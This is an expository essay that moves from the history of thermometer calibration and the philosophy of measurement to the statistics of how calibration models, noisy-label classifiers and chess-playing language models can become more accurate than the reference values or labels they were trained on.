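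People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids seemed to expand when things felt hotter, and used this to build thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numbered scale. Their only reason to trust a thermoscope was that it mostly agreed with touch, yet they came to trust it over touch when the two disagreed. NYU's lecture slides on the book *Inventing Temperature* give an example in which someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, while a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, adds that caves feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

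People could tell that something was wrong with touch without knowing the water's true temperature, because the same water felt warmer to one hand than to the other. Chang calls the attitude behind such corrections the principle of respect. The new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to show that both measure the same thing, but it may correct the old one in particular cases.

Thermometers similarly exposed a fault in one of the reference points used to calibrate them. Makers marked one end of the scale with boiling water, assuming that it always has the same temperature at a given air pressure. Measurements with these thermometers then showed that it doesn't. In 1812, according to the NYU slides, the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.000 °C in a metal one. Steam became the better standard because its temperature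 varied less. In an 1842 experiment by François Marcet, the water boiled at over 105 °C while the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C.

A harder problem was that thermometers filled with different liquids, all marked at 0 and 100 °C, gave different readings between those points. In a comparison that the NYU slides reproduce from Chang's book, when a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol one read 44 °C and a water one read 26 °C. The best liquid would be the one that expands evenly as the temperature rises, but nobody could identify it without already having a reliable thermometer.

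The nineteenth-century physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by their consistency, without trying to settle which was right. As Granados Mateo describes in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, he varied details that should have made no difference. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another. These results were a good reason to reject mercury thermometers, since a single temperature can't have two values 5 °C apart. They were weaker evidence for air thermometers, which could all have shared a bias.

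Agreement between different kinds of instrument reduced that worry. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses the voltage between two metals. The results converged on about −40 °C. The instruments had different weaknesses, and a wrong assumption about how air expands would be unlikely to produce the same error in a voltage. Later, the theory of gases explained why air thermometers had worked so well.

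Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard that they know may be faulty, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. He compares this to using his scratched glasses to see the scratches on them.

### Calibration as modelling

Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between an instrument's "indications", such as the position of a needle, and features of the objects being measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this requires a model of the whole measuring process, including the instrument, the object and their surroundings, so on this kind of account the relation is more than a table that matches needle positions to reference values. For example, a metal measuring rod gets longer when it warms up, and someone who knows the law of thermal expansion can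 correct for this. The reference standard is part of the model too, so people can sometimes calculate how far it departs from what it is supposed to represent.

Tal's best-known example, which Isaac summarises, is the measurement of time. The definition of the second refers to the radiation of a caesium atom at absolute zero. No laboratory can cool an atom to that temperature, so physicists use theory to estimate how far each caesium clock departs from the definition and correct for it. World time comes from a weighted average of many atomic clocks, calculated afterwards, and clocks that agreed better with earlier averages count for more. Any one of the clocks can be wrong, even though together they supply the standard.

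JCGM's definitions allow for this kind of correction. A note to its entry on *metrological traceability* says that a comparison of two standards may count as a calibration if it is used to check and, if necessary, correct the value assigned to one of them. The comparison that exposed the error in the kilogram's working weights was a calibration in this sense.

### Is the reasoning circular?

Chang and Tal hold that people justify a measurement by how well it fits with everything else they have reason to believe, and that measurement doesn't need one standard that is beyond doubt. Philosophers call this view coherentism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two requirements: the results should fit the relevant background theory, and different instruments in different settings should give consistent results. A new standard is better than the old one if it improves this overall fit.

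The obvious objection is that this is circular. Scientists trust air thermometers because of the theory of gases, and they tested the theory of gases with thermometers. A set of beliefs can also be perfectly consistent and still be false, as when every instrument has the same bias.

Coherentists answer that people can usually avoid a particular case of circular reasoning by using another instrument. For example, using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated would be circular, because the thermometer relies on mercury expanding. But the experimenter can first check it against a gas thermometer that measures the pressure of gas held at constant volume. The gas thermometer doesn't rely on expansion, though it has assumptions of its own, and nobody can check every assumption at once.

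Chang accepts this limit. He argues that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", as the NYU slides quote him, and instead measures progress by virtues such as consistency and scope. These virtues can justify calling one thermometer better than another, but they don't show that it is closer to the true temperature, which is what "more accurate" means here. Realists reply that without true values it's hard to explain what scientists mean by an error, or why unrelated methods so often give the same answer.

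Isaac accepts the coherentists' historical account but thinks that successful measurement supports a modest realism. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the electric charge on oil drops, and for him the jiggling was only a source of noise. Early results from different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude, but by 2014 physicists knew the constant to at least nine significant figures. Isaac argues that no convention could have produced such close agreement unless something in the world was stable.

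His argument is less useful for many expert labels, because he restricts it to measurements on scales where the distance between two values means something. Categories give people more freedom, because they can often remove a disagreement by redrawing a boundary, as astronomers did when they changed the definition of a planet and excluded Pluto. If two groups of doctors come to agree about "moderate" disease, they may have learned more about the disease or just settled on the same boundary.

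The history of the thermometer is encouraging for models trained on expert labels, since it shows that people can use an instrument to correct the judgements that first gave them reason to trust it. But the thermoscope's fluid expanded for physical reasons that didn't depend on anyone's reports of how hot things felt, so its agreement with touch was evidence in its favour. A model agrees with its labels because engineers adjusted it to, and two models trained on the same labels may agree with each other for the same reason.

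A closer equivalent of Regnault's test would be to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the camera or the group of graders who labelled the training images, and see whether the model's answers change. If they do, at least some of the answers are wrong. If they don't, all the graders may still have learned the same mistake. Finding that mistake requires evidence whose errors have other causes, as with Pouillet's thermocouple. A biopsy or the patient's later health could provide it.

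## How can a fitted model be more accurate than the measurements it was fitted to?

Averaging repeated analyses of one wheat sample reduces random error, but calibration sets usually contain only one or two analyses of each of several hundred samples. Averaging across samples wouldn't give the protein content of any particular one. Random errors can still cancel when the laboratory fits an equation to all the results, because the equation assumes that samples with similar spectra contain similar amounts of protein, so the result for one sample helps to estimate the protein in another.

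### Averaging over different samples

Suppose 200 wheat samples fall into eight groups of 25. All the samples in a group contain the same amount of protein, and the infrared spectrum shows which group a sample belongs to. The laboratory analyses each sample once, with a random error whose variance is s². A model that predicts the mean result for a sample's group averages 25 analyses, so the variance of its prediction is s²/25. With n samples in p equal groups, each mean uses n/p analyses, and the variance is

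s²/(n/p) = s²p/n

Here p is also the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the model, which has one mean for each group.

Real samples don't fall into identical groups, so laboratories fit lines and curves instead. A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope. At sample i, whose input is x_i, the random errors in the reference values give the line's height a variance of s²h_i, where

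h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)²/Σ(x_j − x̄)²

x̄ is the average input, and the sum runs over all n samples. Statisticians call h_i the leverage of sample i. It is lowest in the middle of the data and rises towards the ends, where a small error in the slope moves the line furthest. Averaging h_i over the samples gives 1/n + 1/n = 2/n, because the numerators add up to the denominator. The average variance is therefore 2s²/n, which is s²p/n with p = 2. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the same expression for least-squares fits with any number of parameters, provided that the errors are independent and have the same variance.

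### When the model beats a single reading

As before, write each reference value as y_i = t_i + b + e_i, where t_i is the true value, b the constant bias and e_i the random error. The model inherits b, as well as the part of the random error that averaging leaves behind. It also has an error of its own, because even perfect reference values would not make the equation pass through every true value. The equation may have the wrong shape, or two samples with different amounts of protein may have the same spectrum. If m² is the average square of this error over the samples, the model's mean squared error is

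b² + m² + s²p/n

If the equation includes a constant, the model's errors average to zero over the fitted samples, so the cross-products vanish as they did for a single measurement.

One reading by the reference method has a mean squared error of b² + s². Since b² appears in both expressions, it makes no difference to the comparison, and the model is more accurate when

m² < s²(1 − p/n)

Suppose a laboratory's protein results have a bias of 0.2 percentage points and a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The laboratory fits an equation with eight parameters to 200 samples, and the equation's own error is 0.3 points.

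| Part of the squared error | Model | One laboratory reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, b² | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Model's own error, m² | 0.09 | none |
| Random error in the reference values | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Square root, in percentage points | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The model is clearly more accurate than one reading and slightly more accurate than the mean of two (0.04 + 0.125 = 0.165), but less accurate than the mean of three (0.123).

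The size of m matters most. If m were 0.5 points, m² would equal s², and the model would be less accurate than a single reading however many samples the laboratory used, because more samples reduce s²p/n but not m².

### Samples that the model has not seen

The expression s²p/n applies to the samples used for fitting, but laboratories want predictions for new ones. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that a least-squares model is, on average, no more accurate on new samples than on the old ones. When the inputs follow a normal distribution, the part of the error that comes from noisy reference values becomes

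(s²p/n) × [1 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)] = s²p/(n − p − 1)

In the wheat example this barely matters, since it raises that part from 0.0100 to 0.0105. But with only 20 calibration samples, that part would be 0.10 on the samples used to fit the model and 0.18 on new ones. If b and m stayed the same, the model would be more accurate than a laboratory reading on the samples used to fit it (0.23 against 0.29) but less accurate on new ones (0.31 against 0.29). With 50 parameters and 100 samples, p/(n − p − 1) is 50/49, so the model would be less accurate than a laboratory reading on new samples even if it had no error of its own.

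For flexible models, the number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to p. *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (Krämer and Sugiyama, 2010) instead measures how far each fitted value moves when its own reference value changes slightly, and adds this up over all the samples. For ordinary least squares, the total is p. A neural network that memorises every training label has a total of n, and its output for each training case is exactly as wrong as the label. A network with millions of parameters can have a much lower total if changing one label hardly affects its output for that case.

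### Experiments with added noise

DiFoggio's *Examination of Some Misconceptions about Near-Infrared Analysis* (1995) lists as a misconception the rule that a fitted method can't be more accurate than its reference, but the rule has survived. In *A new method to improve the accuracy of the near infrared models* (2006), Dardenne and Fernández Pierna wrote that the accuracy of near-infrared models is "never demonstrated to be better than the reference method". The review *Towards reproducible computational drug discovery* similarly says that models that predict the properties of molecules can be expected to do no better than repeating the experiment.

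It is difficult to show that a model is more accurate than its reference measurements because the true values are unknown. Introducing Coates's 2002 article, the editor Tony Davies called the idea statistically sound but hard to convince people of, since they normally judge the instrument against the reference chemistry. To get round the lack of true values, Coates took good laboratory measurements of nitrogen in 100 forage samples, ranging from 0.22 to 4.50 per cent, and treated them as the truth. He then added random errors at three levels, with three sets of errors at each level, and fitted an equation to each resulting set of values.

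The next table compares Coates's results, averaged over the three sets, with the formula. The formula uses m = 0.102, the error of the equation fitted to the original values, and p = 8, because Coates allowed up to seven terms plus a constant.

| Error added to the reference values (points of nitrogen) | Model's error against the original values | Error according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.106 |
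| 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.110 |
| 0.212 | 0.156 | 0.118 |

The model was less accurate than the reference values at the lowest level of added error and more accurate at the other two. The formula gives the same pattern, with the model becoming more accurate once the added error exceeds about 0.106, but the formula underestimates the model's errors. Coates also measured how far the added noise moved the predictions from those of the original equation, and the differences were 0.060, 0.068 and 0.123. With eight parameters, the formula gives about 0.028, 0.042 and 0.060. It would match his figures only if p were between 20 and 40.

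The fitting method may explain part of the gap. Coates used a form of partial least squares, which compresses hundreds of wavelengths into a few components chosen because they vary with the reference values. Noise in those values therefore affects the choice of components as well as the equation built from them. In all three datasets that Krämer and Sugiyama examined, the method had more degrees of freedom than its number of components suggested. With ozone measurements, models with three components had more than ten degrees of freedom. But the excess is smaller when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring wavelengths are, so this may not explain the whole gap.

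Coates tested his equations on the same 100 samples that he had used to fit them. His list of the samples with the largest added errors shows this, since only calibration samples had added errors. For the ten samples with the largest added errors in one of the noisiest sets, the added error averaged 0.429 points and the model's error averaged 0.136. New samples would have been a harder test. If p was about 30, the expression for new samples gives an error of about 0.14 at the middle level, barely below the added 0.149, although the model's error would still be well below the added error at the highest level. His errors also measure scatter around a regression line, which leaves out any constant bias. But the original laboratory values had errors of their own, and Coates's method includes these in the model's error.

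Mortensen fitted a model with three components to 114 infrared spectra of pharmaceutical products and kept 22 more, from a production run, as a separate test set. He then added noise of 2, 5 and 10 per cent to the reference values and refitted the model each time. In cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some calibration samples and predicts them from the rest, the error rose from 0.30 to 4.36. On the test samples it rose only from 0.24 to 0.38.

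The two results differ so much because cross-validation compared the predictions with the noisy values. The result is what Faber, Schreutelkamp and Vedder call an apparent error, which includes the error in the reference values. Mortensen evidently left the test values clean, since noise of that size would have dominated the test error too.

The cross-validation result implies that the largest noise had a standard deviation of about 4.3. With four parameters and 114 samples, the formula gives an expected test error of about 0.84, which is only a fifth of the noise but more than twice the error Mortensen found. He fitted only one model at each noise level, so he may have been lucky. The test samples may also have been near the middle of the calibration data, where leverage is lowest.

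Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, ran a larger test with models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure. They used five fitting methods and eight datasets, ranging from calculated energies to lethal doses in animals. They added noise to the data at up to 14 levels, fitted the models to the noisy values for three quarters of the molecules, and tested the predictions for the rest against both the noisy and the original values. In the four methods whose error growth they compared directly, each extra unit of noise raised the error against the noisy values by 0.36 to 0.98 units and the error against the original values by at most 0.27.

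This doesn't yet show that the models are more accurate than their training data, because independent noise in test values makes any model look worse. For that, a model's error must be smaller than the noise itself. Suppose a model's error is E without added noise and grows by 0.27 for each unit of noise. At noise level s its error is about E + 0.27s, which is less than s once s exceeds 1.37E. If the error grows by only 0.1 per unit, s has to exceed only 1.11E. But a low growth rate doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate, because noise can do little harm to a model that has learned nothing. For one toxicity dataset, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, explained none of the variation between molecules with or without noise.

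The experiment also shows that a model averages out little of the noise when p is too large. Kolmar and Grulke described each molecule with 1,444 numbers and normally compressed these to at most 59 before fitting. With compression, the error of ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, grew at least 5.8 times as fast when measured against the noisy values as when measured against the originals, in the datasets where they could calculate a ratio. Without compression, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.9, because there were at most 750 training molecules and the model therefore had more coefficients than molecules.

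### Errors that samples share

In all these experiments the researchers drew the noise separately for each sample. Errors in a real laboratory are often related, because the same technician or batch of chemicals affects many samples. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n errors is

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

which can't fall below rs². With s = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the average still has a standard deviation of about 0.16 however large n is. Without the correlation, 200 samples would bring it down to 0.035.

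Such errors are easy to miss. Mortensen simulated two laboratories analysing duplicate samples for a year and made one of them read 0.5 units high during the summer. The typical disagreement between them rose only from 0.32 to 0.42, which he considered barely enough to detect the problem. A model calibrated mainly on summer samples would reproduce most of the error.

*NIR PLSR results obtained by calibration with noisy, low-precision reference values* is useful because it examines real measurement noise. The researchers calibrated a model to predict lignin in pine wood using imprecise laboratory values, then tested it on separate samples whose lignin content had been measured more accurately and precisely. The model did much better than cross-validation had suggested, and they concluded that predictions can be more accurate than the reference values used for calibration.

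### The pull towards the mean

Spectra contain noise too. This input noise makes the fitted line too flat, whereas noise in the reference values scatters them around the line.

Suppose wheat samples contain 12 per cent protein on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that noise in a spectrum is equivalent to an error of 1 point. A spectrum that suggests 15 per cent might come from a sample with 15 per cent protein. It might also come from a sample nearer the average whose noise happened to be positive, and samples nearer the average are more common. A model that minimises squared error allows for this by multiplying the distance from the mean by

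variance of true values/(variance of true values + variance of noise) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

It therefore predicts 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 14.4 per cent. By the same calculation, it overestimates samples that are low in protein.

This pull improves accuracy on average but makes it worse for unusual samples. For a sample whose true protein content is d points from the mean, the model's bias is 0.2d and the noise that remains has a variance of 0.8² = 0.64. Its mean squared error is

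0.04d² + 0.64

The average of d² over all the samples is 4, so the model's mean squared error is 0.80. An unbiased laboratory reading with a standard deviation of 1 point has a mean squared error of 1.00, so the model is more accurate overall. But the model's mean squared error exceeds 1.00 when d is more than 3, which means wheat with less than 9 or more than 15 per cent protein. That is about 13 per cent of samples if protein content is normally distributed. A buyer looking for wheat with exceptionally high protein should therefore prefer the laboratory reading, even though the model is more accurate for typical wheat. More calibration samples or better reference values would not change this, because the noise is in the spectra.

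Predicting protein from the spectrum in this way is called inverse calibration. Classical calibration models how protein and the other ingredients produce the spectrum, then works backwards to the protein content. *Uncertainty estimation and figures of merit for multivariate calibration* (Olivieri, Faber and colleagues, 2006) reports that inverse models predict significantly better when the spectra are noisy. A classical model also needs the spectra of all the contributing ingredients, which is impractical for something as complicated as grain.

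A plot of predictions against reference values can exaggerate the pull toward the mean, because noise in the reference values flattens the slope just as noise in the spectra does. A slope of 1 would mean no pull. In the pine study, the slope was 0.51 against the noisy laboratory values but 0.89 against the better values for the separate samples, so much of the apparent pull probably came from noise in the laboratory values.

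### Outside the calibration range

Averaging helps only where the calibration samples provide relevant information. Leverage grows with the square of the distance from the average input. It can't exceed 1 at the fitted samples, but it can further out, and when it does, the model's prediction has a larger random error than a single reading. Olivieri and colleagues advise against extrapolation for this reason.

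The model's error can grow even faster. A straight line may describe wheat between 9 and 15 per cent protein well and be badly wrong at 20 per cent, because no calibration sample showed how the relation bends. Even within the usual range of protein, the equation will give the wrong answer if a load contains a contaminant that wasn't in the calibration samples and absorbs the same wavelengths as protein. Olivieri and colleagues point out that software can often flag such a spectrum as unlike the calibration spectra, but can't correct the prediction. A chemical analysis that the contaminant doesn't affect would still be right.

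### How good do the reference values need to be?

Coates found that the best reference values gave the best predictions, and the formula agrees, since a smaller s always reduces s²p/n. The improvement may be too small to justify the cost. Olivieri and colleagues give an approximate expression for a prediction's variance that separates the sources of error. If r now stands for the noise in a spectrum, expressed in points of protein, the expression is

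hs² + hr² + r²

In the wheat example, h averages 8/200 = 0.04 and s is 0.5. If r is 0.3, the terms are 0.010 from errors in the reference values, 0.004 from noise in the calibration spectra and 0.090 from noise in the new sample's spectrum. Perfect reference values would remove only the 0.010. Averaging several scans of each new sample would help much more, if the noise varied between scans.

A laboratory with a fixed budget also has to choose between repeating analyses and analysing more samples. Suppose it can afford 200 analyses and makes k of them on each sample. The variance of each reference value falls to s²/k, but the number of samples falls to 200/k. At the fitted samples these changes cancel exactly, and s²p/n stays at 0.01. For new samples the expression becomes

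s²p/[200 − k(p + 1)]

which is 0.0105 with 200 samples analysed once, 0.0122 with 50 samples analysed four times, and 0.0182 with 20 samples analysed ten times. Spreading the analyses over more samples is therefore slightly better, and it also makes the calibration cover more kinds of wheat. *True Accuracy of near Infrared Spectroscopy and its Dependence on Precision* similarly argues that very precise reference data may not be the best goal when resources are limited. The laboratory should still repeat some analyses, because otherwise it can't estimate s, and without s it can't tell whether its model is more accurate than a single reading.

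## How can a classifier be right more often than the labels it learned from?

Random errors in numerical reference values cancel because some are too high and others too low. With categories, a model can instead learn the most common label, which can be correct even when many individual labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 scans of benign lumps look the same to a model, and radiologists label 700 of them "benign" and 300 "malignant". The model has to give all 1,000 scans the same answer, and "benign" matches the most labels. With that answer, it is right about every scan, although only 70 per cent of the labels are right.

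The same reasoning works for any number of classes. The best prediction of the label for a given kind of input is the most common label for that kind. If that label is the true class for every kind of input, the best predictor of the noisy labels is also the best predictor of the true classes.

### Error rates below one half

With two classes, the right label is the commonest as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed the simplest case, in which every label has the same probability e of being wrong. Let R be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that only the classifier is wrong is R(1 − e), and the probability that only the label is wrong is e(1 − R). The disagreement rate D is the sum of the two:

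D = R(1 − e) + e(1 − R) = e + (1 − 2e)R

If e is less than one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so a classifier with fewer true errors also disagrees with fewer labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that this holds even when none of the available classifiers is perfect. Engineers can therefore find the most accurate classifier by counting disagreements with unreliable labels, provided they have enough labels. If e is exactly one half, every classifier disagrees with half of the labels, so the count can't rank them. If e is above one half, the least accurate classifier disagrees with the fewest labels.

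| Classifier's true error rate (%) | Disagreement with correct labels (%) | Disagreement when 40% of labels are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 41 |
| 15 | 15 | 43 |
| 40 | 40 | 48 |

The classifier in the last row has the same accuracy as the labels. The other three are more accurate than the labels, and each disagrees with fewer labels than the last one does.

The price is a need for more data. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, the 10-point gap between the second and third classifiers shrinks to 2 points. Chance variation in the measured disagreement rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one fifth as large takes 5² = 25 times as many. In general the number of examples grows as

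1/(1 − 2e)²

which is 1.6 when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, 25 at 40 per cent and 2,500 at 49 per cent.

Angluin and Laird's full result covers a choice among N possible rules, one of which is correct. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up with a rule whose true error rate is below ε, it is enough to pick the rule with the fewest disagreements on

n = 2 ln(2N/δ)/[ε²(1 − 2e)²]

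examples. With a million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 14,000 examples when label errors are very rare and about 350,000 when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. The formula is pessimistic for nearly clean labels. If every label is right, a single mistake is enough to reject a rule, and about 340 examples would do.

The engineers need at least an upper limit for e to use this formula. They can estimate it from the data, because the correct rule disagrees with a share e of the labels and no other rule does better in the long run. Even with enough examples, finding the best rule may take too long. For one important class of logical formulas, Angluin and Laird gave a fast method that works at any error rate below one half, but for some other classes it is very hard to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

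### When experts find some cases harder than others

Human experts mislabel some cases more often than others. Diochnos describes a more realistic model, called Massart noise, in which the error rate varies with the input but is always below one half. The most common label for each input is therefore the true class, so a perfect classifier still disagrees with the labels least often. But the noise can change the ranking of imperfect classifiers. A mistake on an input whose labels are wrong at rate e(x) raises the expected disagreement by only 1 − 2e(x), so mistakes count for less on cases that experts often mislabel.

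For example, suppose experts mislabel 5 per cent of easy cases and 45 per cent of hard ones. Classifier A gets 10 per cent of all cases wrong, all of them easy, and classifier B gets 15 per cent wrong, all of them hard. A's mistakes add 0.10 × 0.9, or 9 points, to its rate of disagreement with the labels. B's add only 0.15 × 0.1, or 1.5 points, so B agrees with the labels more often although A is more accurate.

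A model can learn wrong answers even when the experts' average error rate is below one half. If experts mislabel 10 per cent of all cases but 60 per cent of the patients with one rare disease, the most common label for that disease is wrong, and a model with enough data will learn it.

A theorem by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos proves, shows how much damage concentrated errors can do. In the theorem, an adversary can replace some of the training examples, changing inputs as well as labels. Suppose engineers want a true error rate below 5 per cent, and two rules differ only on a type of case that makes up 5 per cent of the total. Among 10,000 genuine examples, 500 are of this type and have the right label. If the adversary adds 500 of the same type with the wrong label, nobody can tell which rule is correct, however much data they collect in these proportions. The forged examples are only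 4.8 per cent of the total. In general, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε if the adversary controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more of the training examples.

Diochnos also considers a weaker adversary, who can change the labels on a random selection of examples but not the inputs. Learning with this adversary takes no more examples than learning with random errors. The examples the adversary can mislabel are spread over all kinds of input, so the wrong label can't become the most common one for any of them.

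*Label Noise* (2024) studies classification with many classes and label errors that depend on the input. It finds that choosing the classifier that best fits the noisy labels, as if they were all correct, is nearly "minimax optimal", which means that no other method, including one that models how the errors arise, has a much better worst case. This guarantee is general, so a method that uses reliable knowledge about particular experts might still do better.

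### Digits with mostly wrong labels

When there are more than two classes, the correct label can be the most common one even if most labels are wrong. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Who Said What* with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They were mainly interested in doctors' grades of retinal photographs, but used digits first because the true labels are known.

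In one experiment, a small neural network was trained on 50,000 images of digits, after some of the labels had been changed at random to one of the other nine digits. The labels were changed only once, before training began, so a mislabeled image had the same wrong label every time the network trained on it, and repetition couldn't average out the errors. The network was then tested on separate images with correct labels.

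| Training labels that were wrong (%) | Network's error on test images (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 2.29 |
| 80 | 8.23 |

In the last row, the network classified nearly 92 per cent of the test images correctly after learning from labels of which 20 per cent were correct. The wrong labels did so little harm because they were spread evenly over the other nine digits. An image of a seven had a 20 per cent chance of being labelled "7", and a chance of 80/9, or about 9, per cent of getting each of the other labels.

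Among 1,000 similar sevens, about 200 would have the label "7" and about 89 would have each of the others. The difference of 111 is more than six times its standard deviation, so a wrong label would almost never be the most common. Among ten similar sevens, the expected numbers are 2 and 0.9, and a wrong label would often be as common as the right one or more common. The network therefore needs many images that it can recognise as alike. The right label must also be more common than any other, which is no longer true when 90 per cent of the labels are wrong and all ten are equally common. Guan and colleagues found that the network failed badly only at extreme error rates.

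They also estimated how many correct labels the noisy ones were worth. For this they used mutual information, the quantity I(T; L) in the data-processing inequality. If the ten digits are equally common, a correct label carries ln 10, or 2.30, units of information about the true digit. A label that is right 20 per cent of the time carries

ln 10 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/9) = 0.044

units, about one fifty-second as much. By this calculation, 60,000 of the noisy labels are worth about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results, so the network was using nearly all the information available. The same calculation for two classes and a 40 per cent error rate makes a noisy label worth about one thirty-fourth of a correct one, which is not far from the factor of 25 in Angluin and Laird's formula.

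The experiment shows that a network can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Guan and colleagues limit their conclusion to teachers whose errors are random, as theirs were by design. Someone labelling real digits, by contrast, would confuse a seven with a one far more often than with an eight. If 80 per cent of the sevens were mislabelled, most of them as ones, the network would learn to call sevens ones.

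### Memorising the wrong labels

A large network can learn the wrong labels as well as the right ones. In the extreme case, it could store every training image and give each new image the label of the most similar one. If 80 per cent of the labels were wrong, it would be wrong about 80 per cent of the time, because each answer would depend on a single label.

Networks learn gradually and usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. A likely reason is that correct labels reinforce one another. Fitting thousands of sevens labelled "7" requires similar changes to the network's parameters, whereas fitting a seven labelled "4" requires a change that helps with almost no other image. Engineers can therefore use early stopping, which means ending training before the network has memorised most of the wrong labels.

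Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, tested this on photographs. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of 100 categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They labelled the resulting 1.45 million images with the search terms, without checking them. Only 10 to 50 per cent of the labels were right, depending on the category. A network trained on these images and stopped after about 60 passes misclassified 10.56 per cent of the test images. The same type of network misclassified 15 per cent after training on 130,000 images from ImageNet, whose labels people had checked.

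This comparison shows that a large number of less accurate labels can be better than a smaller number of good ones, not that wrong labels are harmless. The Flickr collection was eleven times as large as ImageNet, so even if only 10 per cent of its labels were correct, it would contain more correct labels than ImageNet.

A second test used tiny pictures in ten categories, and about half of the 426,500 training labels were wrong. After about 30 passes through the training data, the network's answers matched almost all the labels in a subset known to be correct, but only about 65 per cent of the labels overall. If half the labels were right and the network had fitted all of those, it must also have fitted about 30 per cent of the wrong ones, although Yilmaz and Heckel say it had fitted very few of them. Early stopping therefore limited memorisation without preventing it. The network classified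 92.15 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 85.2 per cent for the same network trained on 50,000 clean labels.

Yilmaz and Heckel suggest deciding when to stop training by tracking the network's accuracy on a small set of clean labels. If the label errors are random, a larger set of noisy labels kept out of training should also work, because by Angluin and Laird's formula the most accurate version of the network will still disagree with the fewest of those labels.

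The errors in the photographs were also fairly mild. Many of the mislabelled pictures, such as a screenshot labelled "dog", were unrelated to any of the categories. Yilmaz and Heckel found that such errors did less harm than random swaps between categories. The method worked badly for categories with overlapping meanings, where a search for one name also returns pictures of the other. Those errors follow a pattern that the network can learn early, so stopping training sooner doesn't remove them.

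### Choosing the most probable move

A classifier usually gives its most probable answer, whereas models that generate text or chess moves often assign a probability to each possible continuation and then draw one at random using those probabilities. This difference greatly affects whether a model can outperform the people it imitates.

Zhang and colleagues considered a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question. When it draws its answers at random, its average score is the average of the experts' scores. If expert i's average score is R_i and there are k experts, then

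(R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k)/k ≤ the largest R_i

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Such a model can't beat the best expert, even with unlimited training data. It copies the experts' blunders as often as they make them.

Choosing the most probable answer can remove mistakes in the labels. Suppose two chess players each find the best move in the same position 40 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the first plays a move that loses a bishop, and the second plays one that loses a rook.

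| Move | First player (%) | Second player (%) | Model's probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Loses a bishop | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Loses a rook | 0 | 60 | 30 |

If the model samples a move from its predicted probabilities, it plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, the same as the players. If it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time, even though neither player's most frequent move is the best one.

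Engineers control this choice with a setting called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. In the example, the probability of the best move rises to 47 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.1, and it approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a majority vote among the experts, although a move can win without a majority if it has more support than any other.

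Sampling from the model at a low enough temperature provably beats the best expert exactly when always choosing the model's most probable answer does. This can happen with a single expert who sometimes answers at random and otherwise gives the best answer, or with a group of specialists who are each perfect in one area and guess elsewhere. With five specialists and 20 possible moves, the best move gets a probability of 1/5 from the specialist who knows it and 4/5 × 1/20 from the four who guess, which makes 24 per cent. Every other move gets 4 per cent. The one specialist who knows the answer decides the vote because the other four spread their guesses over all 20 moves. If those four all chose the same wrong move, that move would win with 80 per cent.

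### What happened with chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three models, each with about 50 million parameters, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers gave them neither the board position nor the rules. They then rated each model from 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

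| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than the best players in its data |

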